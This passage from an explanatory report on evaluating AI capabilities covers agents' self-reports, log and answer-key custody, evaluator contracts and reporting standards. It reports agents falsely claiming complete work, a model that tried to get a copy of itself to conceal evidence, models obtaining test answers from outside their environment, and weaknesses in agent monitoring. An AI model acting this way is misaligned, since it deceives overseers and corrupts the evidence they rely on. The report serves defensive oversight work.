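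An evaluator who can't run these extra tests should give more weight to the evidence closest to the decision. A company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised should trust a trial on its own jobs more than a benchmark. Poor results in ordinary use are much weaker evidence about a dangerous capability, because most users aren't trying to elicit it.

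## Why an agent's own account can differ from the aggregate record

Suppose an evaluator reports that a coding agent has crossed a threshold because it passes more than half of the day-long software jobs in a suite. A programmer gives the agent a job of that length. Three hours later, it writes that two of its changes broke other features, that it misread the data format and that it may not be able to do this kind of work. The reverse also happens. An agent writes that a job is complete and working, although evaluators have found that it passes only 30% of similar jobs.

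The evaluator may be right whether or not the agent's account agrees with the aggregate record. The record combines results from many runs, tasks and users, while the agent usually reports on a single run, without most of the information the evaluator has.

### One run and two hundred runs

One failure is very weak evidence about a success rate. Suppose the programmer thinks the agent's success rate on such jobs is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, and then the agent fails a job. An agent with the higher rate fails 40% of the time and one with the lower rate fails 60% of the time, so the probability that the agent has the higher rate falls only from 50% to 40%.

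Now suppose the evaluator has 200 independent runs, of which 120 succeeded. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The 80 failures cancel out 80 of the successes and leave 40:

> 1.5¹²⁰ ÷ 1.5⁸⁰ = 1.5⁴⁰ ≈ 11 million

The odds are now about 11 million to one in favor of the 60% rate. Adding the programmer's failed job to the evaluator's runs would lower them only to about 7 million to one.

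Real runs are rarely independent. If the 200 runs were five attempts at each of 40 jobs, with the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, they would carry about as much information as 48 independent runs. The odds would then be very roughly 50 to one. That is far weaker evidence than 200 independent runs would provide, but still far stronger than one failed job provides.

A run full of errors may still succeed. Agents often make wrong guesses and break things on the way to a correct result, and a hidden test checks only the final program. An agent can accurately report mid-run that its program doesn't work and later pass every test. Results on long tasks also vary a lot between attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that the same agent often finishes a long, specialized task in some runs but not in others, and that a reliable comparison takes about five runs per configuration.

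### What the agent doesn't see

Agents often start a run with no memory of other runs, so an agent's account of its work today may not reflect that it failed at the same kind of repair yesterday or completed it 500 times for other users. Some products carry information from one session to the next. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that Claude Code used to rely on a project file called CLAUDE.md for memory and now has many more tools. But notes about one project don't record how the model performs in general.

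An agent's notes can also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming a long job in a new session depends on what earlier sessions recorded. If an earlier session recorded an unfinished repair as complete, the agent may build on that repair.

The agent also stops working before anyone knows the outcome. Evaluators run the hidden tests after it submits, and a company may reverse the agent's change weeks later. In the bank-statement example, the agent whose repair failed in leap years had passed every test it could see, so its report of success was reasonable, though wrong.

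Telling a model how its earlier attempts turned out helps some models more than others. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. The researchers chose the programs so that each model had a 50% chance of writing any given one correctly. After each contract it accepted, the model learned the result, which stayed in the conversation.

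Across 512 of these series, every model still predicted a success rate above 50% at the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made almost no profit. These are old models, but the difference between them shows that access to a record of results doesn't guarantee that a model will adjust to it.

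### A harder mix of tasks

An agent can also do worse for its user than in the suite because the user's tasks are harder. Take an agent that passes 90% of routine jobs and 30% of hard ones:

| Share of hard jobs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% | 60% |
| Four in five | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% | 42% |

If the suite is an even mix of easy and hard jobs and four in five of the user's jobs are hard, the evaluator will report a 60% success rate and the user will see about 42%. Both figures are correct, and the agent is equally capable in both settings. But if the threshold is 50%, the agent is above it on the suite's jobs and below it on the user's. The success rate falls below 50% when more than two thirds of the jobs are hard.

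*Agent Psychometrics* accounts for this effect by predicting success from both the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. A user can roughly correct for it by estimating what share of their own tasks are hard, but only if the evaluator has published separate results for easy and hard tasks rather than a single average.

### Predictions before, during and after the work

Limited information could lead an agent to overstate or understate its own success. But when researchers ask models to predict how well they will do at programming, the models usually overestimate.

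Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 random tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Three models attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same models estimated each attempt's chance of success. The estimating agents could read the program but could not change it or see the test results. Before an attempt, they had only the task description and the original program. During it, they also saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the log. Afterwards, they saw the finished change, and in one variant Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs in it before giving an estimate.

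| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The ordinary estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. They also barely distinguished good work from bad, with an AUROC (the measure used earlier for cheating monitors) between 0.51 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change makes the estimating agent pay less attention to how hard the task is.

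Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the apparent overconfidence. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, partly because overly strict tests reject correct work. In the most extreme case, each model would have had correct work rejected on 30 of the 100 tasks. The real success rates would then be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. Broken tasks could therefore explain at most 30 points of each gap, which is nearly all of Claude's 34 points but only slightly more than half of Gemini's 55.

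The estimates made during the work are closest to the case of the discouraged agent. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell to 17%, ten percentage points below its actual success rate. Its estimates fell by an average of 46 points in attempts that eventually succeeded and 38 points in those that failed, so a drop was a poor guide to which attempts were going badly. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended many attempts that went on to succeed.

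Telling agents to look for bugs lowered their final estimates of success by 12 to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad work, so subtracting a fixed amount would have had the same effect with less computation. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad work, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The instruction clearly helped in one case, a repair to a library catalog that failed. An agent with the ordinary instruction gave the repair an 85% chance of success, while the agent told to look for bugs gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

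A separate agent reviewing the work may judge it differently from the agent that did it. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for an estimate after every tool call and again after it submitted its work. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and all ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas the estimates for Opus 4.5 in the other study fell. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it is hard to say why.

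Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident during the work, and it was the weakest. Only four models could distinguish their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting than at the start. Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

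### How the question shapes the answer

A self-report is text that the model produces in response to a prompt, so it can change with the prompt's wording even when the work is the same, as it did when Kaddour and colleagues asked for bugs. A confident tone is also not a reliable sign that the model has evidence for what it says. While monitoring its own use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

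Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' statements about themselves contain any special knowledge. They measured models' behavior in nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and asked each model to predict its own behavior. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

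Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models also gained little from privileged access to themselves when they saw their own earlier results. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19, while those of a separate model that read the same results reached 0.28. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. Their estimates of their own harmful behavior were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

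Most of these evaluations measure propensity, so they are only indirect evidence about capability. In the one capability test, the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, so self-knowledge could add little. Still, the results suggest that an agent's past results are a better guide to how it usually performs than its own introspection.

### Estimates of running time

Agents also badly misjudge how long their own work takes. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (August 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Each agent estimated how many minutes it would need, and a timer outside its environment measured the actual time. Across 470 sessions, Fable 5's estimates were about three times too long and Sol's about seven times. The errors were worst on short tasks, while some estimates for tasks of several hours were about right.

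In runs that scored at least 95%, Fable 5 overestimated the time by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by 9.9. The errors were no smaller in these runs, so they don't seem to come from agents giving up early, which could make reasonable estimates look too long.

In an earlier part of the experiment, agents had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to estimate their working time at about an hour and a half. That happened to be close to Opus 4.8's actual average of 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5 averaged only 17.5 minutes. When one task took ten times as long as another, the estimate typically rose by a factor of only about 1.7 for Opus 4.8 and 1.5 for GPT-5.5.

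The agents estimated how long they had worked much more accurately when they could find timing information in the record. With a tool that gave the elapsed time, they were almost always right. Without it, they were off by only a few percentage points, because their logs contained file dates and test running times. The estimates became much worse when the experimenters gave the models only a reconstructed log, outside the original harness. Removing the timestamps from that log doubled the error.

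*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found similar problems on 68 mostly short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, while two small open models usually guessed too low. Errors on longer agent tasks could also go in either direction. GPT-4o's estimate afterwards was 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes. Garikaparthi attributes the errors to missing information, because a model learns in training how long people take but has no access to its own speed or to elapsed time while it writes.

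An agent's estimate of how long a job will take is a poor basis for judging whether it has reached a time-horizon threshold, because the threshold depends on how long tasks take people. People can also misjudge time, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they mistakenly thought AI had made them faster.

### Whether training text makes agents underrate themselves

In the August experiment, the agents also scored their own rebuilt programs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20%, and Sol overrated its work by 7 points. Opus 5 underrated its work by 11 to 15 points. It gave itself 86% on two programs that actually scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

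A model's own account may differ from the aggregate record because its training text describes earlier, weaker AI systems, and the model describes itself as if it were one of them. None of these experiments tested this hypothesis directly. The experimenters asked Opus 5 for its score in a separate message after the work, but included the question in the original instructions for Opus 4.8. This change in timing and wording might explain some of the difference between the two models.

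Some indirect evidence suggests that models learn from text how capable particular systems are. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked three recent models to estimate the benchmark scores of named AI systems. The models put 77–80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for ranking newer systems higher. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on systems released after its training data ended. A model's own results normally appear after its training data ends, so it may know less about itself than about its predecessors.

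But Shan and colleagues measured how well the models ranked systems, not whether they scored newer ones too low. A simple statistical method that used no language model also did worse on the newer systems, so part of the decline occurred because those systems were harder to rank. The hypothesis also predicts that models will underestimate themselves, but nearly all the studies of programming find that they overestimate themselves. Outdated text might lower an agent's estimates while something else in its training raises them by more.

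Similar reasoning could explain the time estimates. The essay *coding agents sense of time* argues that Claude gives estimates in human weeks because it learned from project plans and blog posts about human work, and because it has no clock. The August experiment suggests that copying human times can't be the whole explanation. When asked about "a human expert" instead of "you", both agents gave estimates three to four times longer. They evidently allow for being faster than people, but not enough.

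Researchers could directly test whether outdated training text leads agents to understate their own ability by training two copies of a model on text that differs only in how it describes recent AI systems, then comparing the copies' estimates of their own success. Until someone does this, outdated text is only a possible explanation.

### What a self-report can reveal

A self-report can contain information that the score leaves out. In the bank-statement task, a report might reveal a misunderstanding (the agent repaired the wrong months), a shortcut (it copied the expected answers) or a broken test (it requires a function name that the instruction doesn't mention).

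In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model attempted impossible coding tasks. It could mark its work "done" or "not done" and attach a report. The instructions for 12 of the runs did not forbid editing the tests, and in nine of these the model chose "done". Counting only those marks would give nine successes, but all nine reports disclosed the problem. The model did not hide a failure in any of the experiment's 36 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of hiding could still be as high as about 8%, and a larger model might behave differently.

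Admissions of failure appear to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with their actions and files. This record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A sample of 21 is small, but the difference makes sense because an agent that admits a failure has often seen a particular test fail, while one that claims success may not have looked for problems.

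Such an admission also differs from the falling estimates of Opus 4.5. An agent that reports "This test still fails" is describing something it observed and a user can check, while "I will probably fail" is a forecast, and agents forecast poorly.

An invented example shows how much an agent's report should change a user's mind about whether a job succeeded. The agent completes 60% of its jobs properly, and it reports success after 95% of those and 80% of the ones it fails. Out of 100 jobs, it will report success correctly 57 times and wrongly 32 times, so a report of success raises the probability that the job was done properly from 60% to 57 ÷ 89, or 64%. It will report failure 11 times, eight of them correctly, so a report of failure lowers that probability to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%.

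Agents don't always admit failures that are visible in their own logs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of the 774 |
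|---|---|---|
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

The agents' tool calls showed which files they had opened, so lack of information can't explain these false claims. The claims also concealed worse work. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

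False or unsupported claims are common in ordinary use as well. Yang and colleagues checked 435 random reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the requested update never arrived. In another, a new plugin passed a startup test with a simulated program but hung when the user tried it with the real one.

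Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and found that 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Agents may understate their achievements more often than this sample suggests, because users have little reason to object when an agent claims too little.

### What to conclude about one job and about the agent

A user who wants to know whether a particular job succeeded needs evidence from that job. Even if the agent passes 90% of similar jobs, the average doesn't identify which ones fail. The user can get this evidence by checking the report's specific claims against the log and testing the finished program under realistic conditions. Software can do some of this checking. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to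 find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

The aggregate record is much better evidence for deciding whether to give the agent similar jobs in future, provided the user allows for differences in difficulty. One or two failures should change the user's opinion only slightly. Ten failures in ten independent jobs should change it much more, because an agent with a 60% success rate would fail all ten only about once in 10,000 times. The user should then suspect that the jobs are harder than the suite's, that the harness is worse, or that the published result is wrong.

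The agent should report what it changed, which tests it ran, what failed and what it left unfinished. It shouldn't conclude from one bad run that the evaluator's result is false, or cite that result as evidence that the current job succeeded. If a user asks how likely the agent is to succeed, a measured success rate on similar tasks is a better starting point than the agent's impression of how the work is going.

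When an agent reports a shortcut or a broken test, the evaluator should check the log and then every other run of that task. If the agent is right, the same fault may have affected many scores, and correcting them could change the aggregate result.

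## Keeping the evidence: who holds the tasks, logs and results

An evaluator can recheck every run of a suspect task only if somebody kept the logs and nobody has changed them. Evidence custody means controlling who holds, changes, sees and publishes the tasks, logs and results, and recording each step. Good custody lets other people confirm that a published result came from the tasks, model and runs the evaluator describes, but it doesn't make a test better at measuring an ability.

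### Before the runs

Evaluators keep tasks private mainly to prevent contamination. But the first time an agent attempts a private task, the harness sends the instruction, and every file the agent opens, to whoever hosts the model. If the host stores that text, a later model may be trained on it. Evaluators therefore ask for zero data retention, which means the host doesn't keep the text after the model has answered. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists this among the things the company provided "where needed" to outside groups that tested its models. Because the evaluator can't inspect the host's servers and has to rely on a promise, the custody record should name the company that made it.

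The hidden tests don't have to go to the host, since the model being tested never needs to see them. But if another language model grades the work, that model's host will see whatever answers the grader uses.

Evaluators can also put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every task file. Developers who want to keep tests out of their training data can search for the code and delete any document that contains it. The code also helps reveal leaks. If it has 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, and an evaluator gives a model the first eight, the chance of guessing the other 24 is about one in 8 × 10²⁸. If the model completes the code, its training data almost certainly contained it.

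Completing the code doesn't prove that a model saw the answers, because it may have read a web page that quoted only the code. A model may also have seen the tasks but be unable to complete the code, perhaps because it doesn't remember the code or because someone copied a task without it. Putting a different code in each copy of the suite can help the evaluator work out which copy leaked.

Outsiders may also try to steal the files. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators who hold confidential information from several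 AI companies are attractive targets, so they should record who can open each file.

### During the runs

The evaluator should save exact copies of the tasks, harness and scoring script before the first run. A hosted model is harder to keep constant, because the developer can change it without changing its name. The evaluator can ask for a dated version that the developer agrees not to change, and can repeat a few standard prompts at the start and end of testing to look for obvious differences.

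The agent must not be able to alter the log. If the only copy is on the computer where the agent works, an agent with a command line could delete entries. The harness should send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent edit or remove old ones. The concern is realistic because GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. An October post summarized in METR's *Updates* recommends treating the tools that record agents' behavior as "security-critical infrastructure". A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator's own logging software has probably had less testing than OpenAI's system.

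Answer keys need similar protection. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI obtained answers from outside the test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Isolating the test environment is therefore not enough if a model that gets out could reach a copy of the answers.

Evaluators should list every copy of an answer key, including backups, contractors' laptops and files on outside hosting services, and delete the ones they don't need. They should keep the working copy on a scoring machine with no connection to the agent's environment. Once the agent submits its work, they can shut down that environment, move the finished files to the scoring machine and run the hidden tests there. These steps don't help when the answers are already public, as they are for old open-source bugs.

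After the July incident, METR did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. It could do this only because it had kept records of those evaluations.

### After the runs

Evaluators can use a hash, or file fingerprint, to show that nobody has altered a log. If an evaluator publishes the hash on the day of the run and releases the log a year later, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the log hasn't changed. The log stays private in the meantime.

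The contents of a very short file can be guessed from its fingerprint. If the file contains only a score of 0 or 1, for example, anyone can calculate the fingerprints of both possible files and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping the number secret until release.

Fingerprints don't show whether the evaluator left anything out. Suppose an agent passes 120 of 250 runs, or 48%. If the evaluator drops 20 of the failed runs as technical faults, the rate becomes 120 ÷ 230, or 52%, which is above a 50% cut-off. The exclusions may be reasonable, but readers can't tell unless the evaluator numbers every run before it starts and accounts for every number at the end. The list of excluded runs should give the reason for each exclusion and identify who made the decision, ideally someone who didn't know the score.

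The evaluator should keep the logs for as long as anyone relies on the result, because people may find faults in the tasks or the analysis years later. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could reanalyze METR's time horizons because METR had kept and shared data on individual runs.

Evaluators who correct a published report should keep the original version available. When METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both versions. Each had an appendix that described the review process and listed the differences between the two, so someone who had relied on the first version could check whether the changes affected their argument.

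### A sample record for one run

This invented record covers one attempt at the bank-statement task, in which the agent repaired the program but missed a problem in leap years:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 147 of 250, assigned on November 2, 2026, before testing began |
| Task | Version 1.3, private, marker string in every file, fingerprint 7c1e…09ab |
| Answer key | On the scoring machine only; two named employees can open it |
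| Model | Dated version, high reasoning effort, safeguards on |
| Host | The developer, which has agreed to zero data retention |
| Harness | Version 2.0, no internet access, limit of 8 million tokens, fingerprint e408…b3d2 |
| Time | November 4, 14:02 to 14:51 UTC |
| Log | 212 entries on a separate machine; fingerprint 51fa…c67e, published at 15:00 |
| Agent's report | Success |
| Score | 0, with 19 of 20 hidden tests passed |
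| Review | First reviewer questioned the leap-year test; second reviewer found that the instruction covered it; score unchanged |
| Exclusion | None |
| Sharing | Developer saw the log on November 9 and requested no redactions |
| Retention | Until at least November 2031 |
| Corrections | None as of December 1, 2026 |

The fingerprints here are shortened to their first and last four characters, but a real record would give them in full. Software can fill in most of these entries. The review and sharing entries take more effort, but they let a skeptical reader see who made each judgment and who had a chance to influence it.

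### Openness and secrecy

Published tasks are easy for outsiders to check. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the problems and tests were public, but that also let models memorize some of the answers. Private tasks are more likely to stay out of training data, but readers have to take the evaluator's word that the tasks are fair. Publishing the logs can reveal private tasks, since a log usually contains the instructions and often a working solution. In hacking or biology, published logs could also help an attacker.

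Partial release is a common compromise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, then wrote a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Evaluators can also publish a few examples from a task suite. Readers may suspect that the evaluator chose the best ones, so publishing fingerprints of all the tasks first and then letting an outsider pick which to reveal would be more convincing.

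An evaluator can also wait to publish a task suite until it is no longer in use, as examiners do with old exam papers. Some contracts already include delays. In excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, one agreement's confidentiality rules expire after two years, except for trade secrets. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years. Evidence released after that long could still show whether the evaluator had been honest, but it would come too late to affect decisions about the model.

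Independent reruns are a stronger check, because a second group repeats the test instead of reading about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Reruns are fairly easy for a public benchmark and a released model, but much harder for a test of dangerous capabilities, where the tasks, harness and model version may all be private.

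Reruns can also be too expensive. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It asked outside experts to review its methods and results because few organizations had the equipment to repeat the work. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Such a review can expose a poor method, but it is less likely than a rerun to catch a mistake in carrying it out.

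Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust between developers and evaluators. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The processor signs a statement that includes fingerprints of the software it loaded, and others can check the signature. A developer could supply a private model and an evaluator private tasks, without either seeing the other's files. The signed statement would confirm which model was tested on which tasks, but not that the harness was adequate or that the developer later released the same model.

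This is the least tried of the four compromises. Chip makers sell suitable processors, and researchers have built prototypes that run benchmarks on small open models. Evaluators of leading closed models still rely mostly on contracts and on computers that the developer controls.

### The terms evaluators work under

Those contracts determine how much of the custody record an evaluator can publish. In OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, one agreement required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. Another excerpt counted the terms of the agreement itself as confidential, so an evaluator might not have been free to disclose the restrictions on its work. Evaluators have since obtained better terms:

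| | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Employee-like access for six people | Selected models, data and records, which vary by assessor |
| Who may redact | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who may delay or block | OpenAI, whose approval METR needed | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request delays and bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models |
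| Who publishes | METR | METR | Each assessor |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; companies supply access and tokens | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check METR's post only for confidential information, not approve its conclusions. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone in response to the review. It was free to publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An informal understanding is least reassuring when the findings are damaging, because the company then has the most reason to use its legal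 rights.

Anthropic's October terms are stronger on this point. The company cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing everything could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of its computing power and training. Evaluators therefore see the private information and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted a report and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence, a right it used in November.

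OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. The four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each have their own assignment. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

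Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine some of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and cheating, along with a large number of logs from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI must approve the staff members and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

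The restriction on internal-only models is serious for anyone checking a capability threshold. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so a model could cross that threshold months before its release. If Transluce found a problem in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI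 declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Some researchers consider this access too limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. I think Von Arx is right about employees, because an evaluator can't request a log it doesn't know exists. But the right to publish refusals is an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol.

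Payment creates a separate conflict of interest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR can afford to refuse because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and the payment never depends on their results. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

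Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the company for future access and may have other ties to it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

### What STREAM asks a report to disclose

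Even an evaluator with generous publication rights may leave out details that readers need. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, although they expect it to be easy to extend to hacking and automated AI research. A report should disclose:

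| Topic | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The danger the test concerns, which results would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with a response |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the evaluator created and checked the grading rules, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how the evaluator tried to get the best performance |
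| Performance | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they performed and how their test differed from the model's, or why the report uses another comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have refuted it, predictions about near-term performance, the time available to study the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements |

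The standard includes questions about what would have refuted the conclusion and whether the evaluator set those conditions in advance. The first question addresses the weakness that Stein-Perlman found in companies' reports. Disclosing the time available lets readers judge whether anyone could have studied the results properly before release.

To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols to use open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score or compare it with earlier ones unless the report documents the changes.

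When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party, but they no longer depend only on the developer.

STREAM grades only the quality of the report, so a developer could score well by describing a weak test thoroughly. Its summary checklist includes the number of runs, but not a list of excluded runs or file fingerprints. Adding both would make it much harder for an evaluator to drop failed runs unnoticed.

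## Reaching a verdict when the evidence disagrees

Even a report that discloses everything STREAM asks for ends with a judgment, and careful readers of the same evidence can judge it differently. An evaluator has three verdicts to choose from:

| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Crossed | The system meets every condition in the threshold's wording, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the evidence give the same answer |
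| Not crossed | The system fails a condition it would have to meet, on tests hard enough to find its limit and after serious elicitation |
| Cannot rule out a crossing | The evidence supports neither of the other verdicts, and the evaluator states how likely a crossing is and what would settle the question |

The wording of the threshold affects how much evidence each verdict takes. A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking by showing either of two abilities, so an evaluator has to rule out both to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress requires both that progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. An evaluator has to establish both conditions to conclude that the threshold has been crossed, but can rule out a crossing by disproving either one. If the doubling is 60% likely, the cause is 80% likely, and the two are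 independent, the chance that both hold is only 48%.

"Cannot rule out" also covers a wide range of probabilities. An evaluator could use the phrase whether the chance that a system has crossed the threshold is 5% or 60%, and readers need to know which.

### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

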